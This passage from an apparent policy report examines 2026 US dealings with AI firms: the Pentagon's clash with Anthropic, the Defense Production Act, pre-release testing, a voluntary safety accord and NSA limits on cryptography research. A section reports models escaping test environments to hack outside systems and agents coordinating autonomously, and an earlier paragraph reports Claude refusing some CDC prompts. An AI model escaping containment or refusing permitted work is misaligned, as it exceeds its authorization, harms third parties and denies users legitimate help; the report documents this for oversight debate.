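The government's best argument concerns accountability for the use of force. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither soldiers nor voters chose Anthropic's managers. A commander also needs to know before an operation that the tools will work. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nobody suggested malice, but a similar refusal during a battle could cost lives. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company remaining a supplier while reserving control over lawful military uses.

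Anthropic's best argument is that the maker of a model knows a good deal about where it fails, and that an unreliable system for selecting targets endangers the army that uses it. Anthropic also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. The department tests each new model and decides when to install it, so it could have kept an old version running while it looked for a replacement. The department had also worked with the two restrictions for about two years and praised the results.

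Both sides agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers. Thayer's point is a good reason to choose another supplier, and perhaps to keep Claude out of contractors' military systems too. It doesn't justify telling companies to end unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for that order.

### The Defense Production Act

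Hegseth never carried out his other threat, which was to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them. Three of the act's powers are relevant here.

Priority orders let the government require a company to accept a contract and perform it before its other work. The Pentagon attaches priority ratings to roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly without dispute. The allocation power lets the president direct how materials, services and facilities are distributed. In the Korean War, officials used it to divide up steel, copper and aluminium. Voluntary agreements let competitors cooperate at the government's request with protection from antitrust law, as medical suppliers did during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI companies could use such an agreement to share safety findings or computing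 power, but it would not protect them if they jointly refused a government demand.

Presidents have used the Defense Production Act in civilian emergencies. In January 2001 Bill Clinton and then George W. Bush made natural gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility that they feared could not pay. In March 2020 Donald Trump used it to require General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never made but was already preparing to produce. The reporting duty in Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI rested on a different part of the act, which lets the government collect information from industry.

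None of these cases is much like forcing a company to change how its product behaves. The government's demands on an AI company could take several forms, and the legal case gets weaker as they become more intrusive:

- Supplying an existing model ahead of other customers. This is close to what the act was written for, and a company would probably have to comply.
- Supplying the same model without the usage policy. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could say that a usage policy is such a term, since all its customers accept one. The government could answer that the exception is about price and delivery, and that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for the military.
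- Retraining the model. The regulations also let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply. The government could reply that Anthropic already tailors models for national security users, so it sells that service.
- Handing over the weights so that government engineers could change the model themselves. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. An order to surrender the weights would look a lot like a requisition under another name.

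The exceptions in the regulations protect a company less than they seem to, because the Commerce Department wrote them and could amend them. The statute only requires the president to find that a company can perform the order. But a court might doubt that legislators who were thinking about steel meant to let officials decide what a product will not do. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate its freedom of speech, though it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

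Even if the government clearly won in court, it might not get a good model, because the act excludes contracts of employment and so could not stop researchers from resigning. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for such a company, or up to a year in prison, which its executives would take more seriously. The act is therefore much better suited to getting more of an existing model than to getting a new one from unwilling staff. The threat of using it may still work, because a company cannot be sure how a court would rule in wartime.

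### Rivals, cooperation and later disputes

Anthropic's refusal did not start a wider boycott. Google, OpenAI and xAI had also received Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in the summer of 2025, and Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Hegseth's January instruction required the words "any lawful use" in every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably accepted them in some form. Whether the safety layer limits the department in practice depends on terms that outsiders have not been able to test in a dispute.

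Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in Washington supporting Anthropic, and several technology trade groups filed another. Neither company lost contracts because of the briefs. A company that resists the Pentagon can probably expect competitors to take the work while the wider industry objects to the precedent.

Anthropic's cooperation with the government resumed quickly. On 27 February Trump had written of the company's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it". By 17 April Amodei was at the White House discussing how agencies could use Mythos, and press reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. Lin's injunction had suspended the president's ban by then, but no court had required officials to seek the company out. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.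 The government evidently wanted to punish Anthropic and use its best model at the same time. A company without a model like Mythos might have waited much longer for a White House meeting.

The courts only partly restrained the executive. They stopped the broadest measures within a month, and the government gave up defending Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. But the courts did not restore Anthropic to the Pentagon's supply chain, and the second designation stayed in force throughout the litigation. In a later dispute, officials could avoid many of the errors Lin found by using the 2018 act from the start, giving notice and saying less on social media. If the full D.C. Circuit reverses the September ruling, though, officials will have lost the more useful of the two statutes.

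One dispute cannot show how often companies give in. This one became public because Anthropic refused the department's terms and sued, and could afford to do both. When a company quietly accepts the terms, there is no court judgment, and more companies have reason to accept after the September ruling.

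## Government testing and approval before release

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a model the military already had. In the summer of 2026, American officials began to intervene earlier, between the end of training and the public launch. They relied on an executive order with voluntary terms and informal requests.

### Testing by agreement, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 the Biden White House had already announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have outside experts test their models before release, to guard the weights against theft, and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made part of what they had promised compulsory until Trump revoked the order.

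Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and it survived the change of government in 2024. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. Both institutes test models by agreement with the developers, and neither can compel access to a model or block its release. In late 2024 they jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

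In May 2026, CAISI signed further agreements covering evaluations before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had just changed directors. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days. An institute that tests by agreement needs the trust of the companies and the administration, and a director from one of the companies may find it hard to keep the trust of both.

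### The order of 2 June, step by step

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes between the draft that Trump refused to sign on 21 May and the text he signed privately on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order gives it up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials who must be consulted, but gives the Secretary no power to decide.

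Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the result fairly in its title. But the shorter period of 30 days is not long for fixing every flaw that a very capable model might find. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it.

**Nomination.** Developers choose whether to put a model forward, and they may approach the government while it is still under development. Nothing in the text that the White House published lets officials nominate a model or requires companies to report models above a certain size or amount of computing power. A company can therefore stay away if it thinks its model is not good enough at hacking to qualify, or if it doesn't want to find out whether it is.

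The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The decision is based on classified benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that measure what a model can do. Hacking benchmarks typically include tasks such as finding flaws in software or breaking into a simulated network, but the NSA's tasks and threshold are secret. Officials share the results with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why.

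Keeping the tasks secret is reasonable, because foreign governments could learn from a published list what the NSA considers difficult, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. The more serious limitation is that only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

Under Trump's AI order, the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Some summaries, including PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), describe this as 30 days before public release. The difference could matter a lot to a company's schedule, because the order doesn't limit how long the partners have the model before the public gets it.

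Trump's order shares a purpose with Biden's, but it invites companies to hand over the model and wait before releasing it, whereas Biden's required them to hand over test results. PPC Land also describes the order as closely mirroring Biden's requirement, which overstates the similarity.

The order mentions protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and terms on how the government may use the model, but leaves the details to later negotiation. The obvious use is to find and fix flaws in government systems. A separate part of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. The order is unclear on whether the NSA may also use a company's unreleased model against foreign networks.

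**Early users.** The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to protect critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that agencies should help to obtain such tools. Early access is also worth money, because a firm that gets the model a month before its competitors can repair its systems and build products sooner. CNBC's July report that officials were dictating the list therefore mattered to many firms besides the developers. The White House denied the report, but both accounts could be roughly true if companies proposed names and officials rejected some.

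The order sets no penalty for a company that declines. One clause bars reading the section on frontier models as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so if officials kept a model for 60 days, the developer could not sue under the order to enforce the 30-day limit.

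### Two interventions before the rules existed

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the benchmarks and the voluntary framework. Officials acted sooner. The export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came ten days after the signing, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 followed two weeks later.

The export controls did not depend on the order, because the department was using older powers over sales to foreigners. This weakens any assurance that the scheme is voluntary. The licensing clause limits only how officials may interpret one section of the order, and leaves all the government's other powers intact.

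OpenAI followed an approval procedure for GPT-5.6 that officials had not finished writing. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch within about twelve days, much faster than the order's 30 days. A defender of informal methods could reasonably cite that speed as a success, but nobody outside the talks knows what officials tested or what result would have led them to refuse approval.

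The administration presented its finished framework at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the meeting as an attempt to end confusion about how the government would treat new models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details. The meeting therefore ended the confusion only for the companies that attended.

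Smaller AI companies were unhappy about this, according to Nolan. Their complaint seems justified, because a small developer cannot tell whether its next model is likely to be covered, how long a review might take, or how to prepare for one, while its largest competitors can. Keeping the test questions secret protects national security, but it is hard to see what foreign spies would gain from knowing the deadlines or which official makes the final decision.

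### Models that hacked on their own

The June order responded to what people might do with a model like Mythos, but by August officials also had to consider what models were doing without instruction. The White House meeting followed several incidents in which advanced models seemed to have gone rogue, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). In one incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, autonomous agents coordinated with each other. OpenAI published an account of how they did it.

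Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In late September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

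A review before release is poorly suited to this problem. Many of the incidents happened while companies were testing models they might not yet have offered to the government, so even a perfect version of the June scheme could have missed them. To prevent such incidents, someone has to monitor training and testing inside the company. The administration accepted this in September and left the monitoring to the companies.

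### The September accord

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the first draft of the Trump AI accord, and administration officials helped shape the text. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises press reports that Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support.

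Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, which explains the accord's title.

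The accord consists of four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the model itself.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
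- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties, and the original text had no dates. It includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which doesn't commit anyone to anything. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but on the same day he promised that the government would not limit the development of AI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of the things in the accord or had promised to.

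| | Commitments of July 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Seven companies at first | Any developer that comes forward | Six companies |
| Main risks | A wide range | Hacking | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, misbehaving models |
| Outside tester | Independent experts | NSA and other agencies | An auditor that the company hires |
| Wait before launch | None | Up to 30 days before partners get access | None |
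| Stated penalty | None | None | None |
| Public text | Yes | Order yes, testing framework no | Yes |

When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, he did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

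The external audit is the most important of the four layers, because everyone else involved works for the company or sits on its board. It is also the easiest to weaken. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work, but the question is still a good one. The company chooses and pays its AI auditor, much as it would a financial auditor. A public board inspects the financial auditors of listed American companies and can discipline them, but AI auditors have no such overseer under the accord.

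The auditor's task is also limited to assessing whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A company that carefully follows weak standards could therefore get a clean report. The regular meetings on standards might correct this if the stricter companies persuade the others, but the signatories might instead settle on whatever the least careful of them will accept.

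### How a voluntary scheme comes to bind

Suppose a company is deciding whether to refuse a government review. Waiting for the review would cost it *c*, retaliation for refusing would cost it *L*, and it thinks the chance of retaliation is *p*. Leaving principle aside, the company should cooperate if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

Even a small chance of retaliation can give a company reason to cooperate. If, to use invented numbers, the delay would cost $300 million and retaliation would cost $5 billion, cooperating is cheaper whenever the chance of retaliation is above 6%. The $5 billion figure is plausible, since Anthropic estimated that the measures against it could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. Officials don't need to threaten companies that remember what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress cites Trump's record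 of retaliating against enemies as one reason to regard the scheme as voluntary only in name. Companies may also consider that Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force.

Much of the cost of waiting comes from losing ground to competitors, so if they wait too, the delay might cost a company $50 million instead of $300 million. A 1% chance of retaliation is then enough to make waiting worthwhile. Retaliation also probably becomes more likely when competitors wait, because a company that refuses alone is conspicuous. A scheme like this can therefore be fragile at first and very stable once most of the industry has joined.

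Government contracts add to the pressure to take part. After the order came out, TechTarget warned that businesses that work with federal agencies may find that participation is an unofficial requirement. An agency would not need a new law to prefer suppliers whose models had been through the process, and a losing bidder would find it difficult to prove that this was why it lost.

Companies also commit themselves to cooperating when they plan for the tests. The law firm Skadden suggested in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that developers prepare for the classified tests and consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. Once a company has built the wait into its schedule and hired people with security clearances to deal with the NSA, cooperating again takes little extra effort.

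The accord has no penalties of its own, but ordinary law can provide some enforcement against a company that signs it and ignores it. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception of consumers. Investors can sue a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to, if it misdescribes its safety controls. And if a model causes harm, a court may ask why the developer skipped precautions that its competitors took.

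Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign the accord while their leaders were guests at the White House, so the pressure to sign that day can't have been overwhelming. The administration probably cared less about a one-page promise than about controlling the release of a model that can break into networks. Officials will likely press companies hardest to cooperate where they believe national security is at stake, and much less elsewhere.

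### Speed, secrecy and favouritism

The main argument for informal arrangements is speed. Officials finished the testing framework about two months after the order, while Congress has spent years discussing frontier AI without passing a general law on it. Officials can also change an informal scheme quickly. Biden's order identified powerful models partly by how much computing went into training them, and such a threshold can go out of date within a year or two, but the NSA can replace a benchmark as soon as models outgrow it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance defended working with companies instead of regulating them. Companies may also tell officials more when they do not expect a fine. Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about the weaknesses in cryptography before they told the public,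 apparently without any AI-specific statute requiring it.

The argument against informal requests is that nobody can check how officials use their influence. A regulator that refuses a licence normally has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge in court. If an official phones a company and asks it to delay a release, there is no written decision to appeal. The company could claim that the request was an unlawful threat, but it would have to prove that, and it would be suing an official whose goodwill it needs for its next model.

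Favouritism is hard to detect because the test results are classified. If the administration cleared one company's model in twelve days and held another's for thirty, outsiders couldn't tell whether the reason was the models' abilities or the companies' politics, and the two companies might not know either. No public evidence shows that officials have favoured any company in review times, but favouritism would leave little public evidence.

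Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the tests are any good. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that hacking incidents will have greater consequences as models improve, and was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the same university, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. His view is plausible for internal controls, which companies are still inventing, but less convincing for release decisions, where the government already intervenes and the open question is whether it follows any rules.

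The informal approach is easiest to defend in an emergency, such as the weeks after Mythos appeared, when officials had no procedure and little time. It becomes harder to defend each month it continues. By December the administration could have, without revealing any test questions, published the deadlines, named the official who decides, and let companies ask for a second opinion.

Flexibility is also politically risky for the companies that prefer it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but as building significant institutions, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. Skadden thinks the framework could become the basis for more substantial federal oversight. A later president hostile to a particular company could keep the framework and apply it much more harshly, and the company would have no statute to cite in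 its defence.

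## Secrecy rules and security clearances for AI research

AI developers know roughly what a model can do before officials test the finished version. In the autumn of 2026, American officials tried to control the research through which developers learn this. They started with cryptography, the mathematics behind secret codes, where a discovery can do harm even if the company never releases the model that made it. A method for breaking a cipher may fit in an email, and once it is sent, restricting the model cannot stop others from using the method.

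### Where officials can intervene

Suppose a researcher asks an unreleased model to look for weaknesses in a common cipher, and it finds one. The government could have required the researcher to get a security clearance, which is permission to handle secrets granted after a background investigation, before the work began. It could allow the work but insist on seeing significant findings first, which would give an agency time to repair its own systems or attack other people's systems. It could review the researcher's paper before publication and ask for cuts. It could also limit what customers ask of the model by making the company train it to refuse certain requests or block them with monitoring software.

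Giving the agency a first look delays a company only briefly if the agency replies quickly, while a clearance rule can stop the work for months. Limits on customers affect people who have never dealt with the agency, and they are hard to design well. Cryptographers test a cipher by trying to break it, so a model that refuses to attack ciphers can't help a cipher's designer test it, although the refusal also blocks thieves.

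### The encryption findings of autumn 2026

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in private talks during the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

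*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) carries a Reuters report of 6 December, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic's cryptography research had been paused since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. OpenAI had also paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the NSA's order to only a week before the Reuters report, which is hard to reconcile with a pause that began in October. According to Faisal's (2026) summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency.

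The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA separately called them a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). Both descriptions can be right, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once the attacks improve.

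In a joint statement published three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. The companies evidently accepted secrecy about results but did not want the research halted.

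The next day, Reuters described rules that the NSA had already shared with the companies. The table separates what was reportedly happening from what was only being considered.

| | Already happening | Under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused cryptography work at the NSA's request | Clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work |
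| Findings | The companies told the government of their own accord | A requirement that the NSA see significant findings first |
| Publication | Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods after consulting officials | No proposal reported |
| Customers | Anthropic and OpenAI were adding safeguards | Limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses |

Reuters could not establish whether the proposals were meant as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. On 8 December the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

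The pause very probably happened. Several news organisations reported it, citing people with knowledge of the matter, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and "who sees what when". It is less clear whether the NSA asked the companies to pause or ordered them to. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the agency "directed" them, which goes further than Reuters, and adds that its legal authority to do so is unclear. In Reuters's account, the direction was informal. It went further than the summer's interventions, which had delayed products, because it stopped a line of inquiry at three companies, apparently without a written order that anyone could challenge.

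### Nuclear data, secret from the start

American law has a much stricter model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. It covers the design of nuclear weapons, the production of their nuclear material and the use of that material for energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning the law treats it as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until officials declassify it, even if a private person worked it out without government money or documents.

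From the mid-1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission let companies see restricted data if their staff obtained clearances, and it declassified much of reactor science so that a civilian industry could grow. It kept control of other fields. When a private company, KMS, wanted to research laser fusion around 1970, the commission made it work under a government contract, even though KMS was paying for the research.

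In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article in March. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is compatible with free speech, and the rule remains law.

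Nuclear secrecy was reinforced by the need for special materials, but secrecy about mathematics has no equivalent. Somebody who knows how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is expensive and hard to hide. Finding an attack on a cipher may take a huge amount of computing power, but using it may take far less.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to anyone who seeks an American patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can be imprisoned for up to two years. The inventor can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation, which the born-secret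 rule does not guarantee to somebody like Morland.

The act is still in force, and roughly 6,000 secrecy orders were in effect in the early 2020s. The orders cause little public dispute because most of these inventions have military uses and many of the inventors work for defence contractors, who expect secrecy. Academic cryptographers did not expect it. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, received an order covering a cipher device. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within about two months.

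The act has a gap for AI companies because it depends on a patent application, and a company that finds a flaw in a cipher has little reason to file one. Patent law also does not protect mathematical theorems.

### The NSA and the academic cryptographers

The closest precedent for the autumn of 2026 is the dispute that began in the 1970s, when university researchers started to publish serious work on codes. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that its members might break arms-export rules by presenting cryptography papers at a conference. On a lawyer's advice, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his students' work himself so that they would not bear the legal risk. Nobody was prosecuted, and in 1978 the Justice Department's lawyers advised that requiring a licence to share privately developed cryptographic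 ideas would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a truce. In 1981, a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse them. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented. Many authors took part, and the agency objected to only a small share of the papers. The scheme fell out of use as the field grew and more of it moved abroad.

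It worked best on people whose employers needed the government. In 1989 Xerox, a large federal contractor, sent the agency a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. A reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

During the 1990s the government fought over encryption products instead. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls the Clipper Chip of 1993, which would have let agencies obtain the keys to private messages. The cryptographer Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the plan. The government had also lifted most export limits on strong encryption by 2000.

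Voluntary review was weak in 1981 because cryptographers were scattered across universities and needed little equipment. In 2026 an official could reach the people responsible for most of the strongest AI-assisted work with three telephone calls. This concentration makes a request far more effective at first and probably explains why the pause took hold so quickly.

### The missing legal power

None of these laws clearly gives the NSA authority over a mathematical discovery that a company makes with its own money. The born-secret rule covers only nuclear matters. Barack Obama's 2009 executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A company's own finding might qualify after the company hands it over under an agreement, so a cautious lawyer has reason to settle the terms of a first look in advance.

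Export controls are the most promising tool for officials. The Commerce Department can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export, much as it did with Fable in June. But the rules generally exempt published research, so they are better at delaying the spread of secrets than preventing it.

Clearances give the government a way around the free speech problem. A person who accepts one signs an agreement to protect secrets and, for some kinds of information, to submit writing for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer. The book contained no classified information, but Snepp had published it without the review he had promised. A researcher who signs such an agreement may therefore lose a free speech case that an ordinary citizen would win.

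### Objections and replies

Critics most often object that others will find the same mathematics. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", the security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which is good evidence that a third team could do so. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, secretly devised a method of public-key encryption that three researchers at MIT reinvented in 1977.

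Defenders of secrecy can reply that a delay is useful, and sometimes it lasts for years. By 1974 IBM knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it quiet after talking to the NSA. Outsiders didn't publish it until 1990. IBM had designed the standard American cipher to resist the attack, so the secrecy protected users. A few months of secrecy could also protect users in 2026 if banks and governments use the time to change their encryption.

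This reply is a better defence of withholding results than of stopping research. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and pointed to estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead, at least in this field. It also left the defenders knowing less. Castro argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The companies could have continued the work in secure facilities and reported what they found to the affected software makers. It is hard to see why that would have been worse, unless officials thought the companies' security was too weak to prevent theft. That worry is reasonable, but the remedy is to improve the companies' security.

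Soghoian also doubts that anyone outside the NSA can tell whether its codebreakers or its defenders make the decisions. The agency has earned some of this distrust. Castro cites the 2013 leaks, which showed that it had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating keys. It also reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, until the tool that exploited the flaw was stolen and criminals used it in the 2017 WannaCry attack. A right for the NSA to see findings first would be easier to accept if CISA and the standards agency, NIST, saw them at the same time, and if the findings had to reach whoever could fix the problem by a deadline.

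The free speech objection is strong against a ban on publishing and weaker against the other measures. Courts rarely let the government stop publication in advance. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and officials relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A judge might see running a model on thousands of chips as conduct rather than speech. Academics who lose access to a tool because a company changed its policy would also have to show that officials coerced the company, since the First Amendment binds only the government.

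### What clearances do to a company

The most immediate effect is on hiring. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, and AI companies recruit worldwide. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work once it was classified. A company would have to seek exemptions for them, move them to other projects or lose them. The remaining researchers might have better job security but would find it harder to leave, because they could not publish their best work or describe it to an uncleared employer. That would reduce the staff mobility that currently protects companies from coercion.

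Secrecy rules also divide a company's leadership. Under the rules for cleared contractors, certain senior managers must hold clearances, while the board can formally exclude its other members from classified matters. The excluded directors may then vote on the budget of a project without being allowed to know its details. The external auditors that the companies promised to hire under the September accord would need clearances to check whether the controls on the most dangerous research are effective.

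Investors would know even less, because securities rules require companies to leave classified information out of their public filings. But a listed company might have to disclose an unclassified request to pause research if it matters to the share price. Such news can move markets. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value after the December warning, according to Wheatley, so anyone who had known about the warning in advance could have made a lot of money.

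Secrecy rules can limit an executive's defence in court, as they did for Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest. A jury convicted him of insider trading in 2007. He maintained that he had been optimistic about Qwest because he expected secret government contracts, and that the NSA had withdrawn the work after he refused to join a surveillance programme he thought illegal. He could not show the jury most of the classified evidence, and the public still can't judge whether his account was true.

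All this makes companies dependent on the agency. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts have since rarely questioned the reasons for refusing one. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 after opposing a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. If a company's best researchers needed clearances to do their jobs, officials could halt a project by suspending a few clearances, and the company would have less legal recourse than Anthropic had against the Pentagon. Extending such a system from cryptography to AI research in general would come close to creating a national project, even if private investors still owned all the companies' shares.

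## Government ownership, from minority shares to nationalization

In 2026 Americans used the word "nationalization" for secrecy rules that can let officials control a company the government doesn't own, for government shareholdings that may carry no control, and for most arrangements in between.

### Six forms of ownership and control

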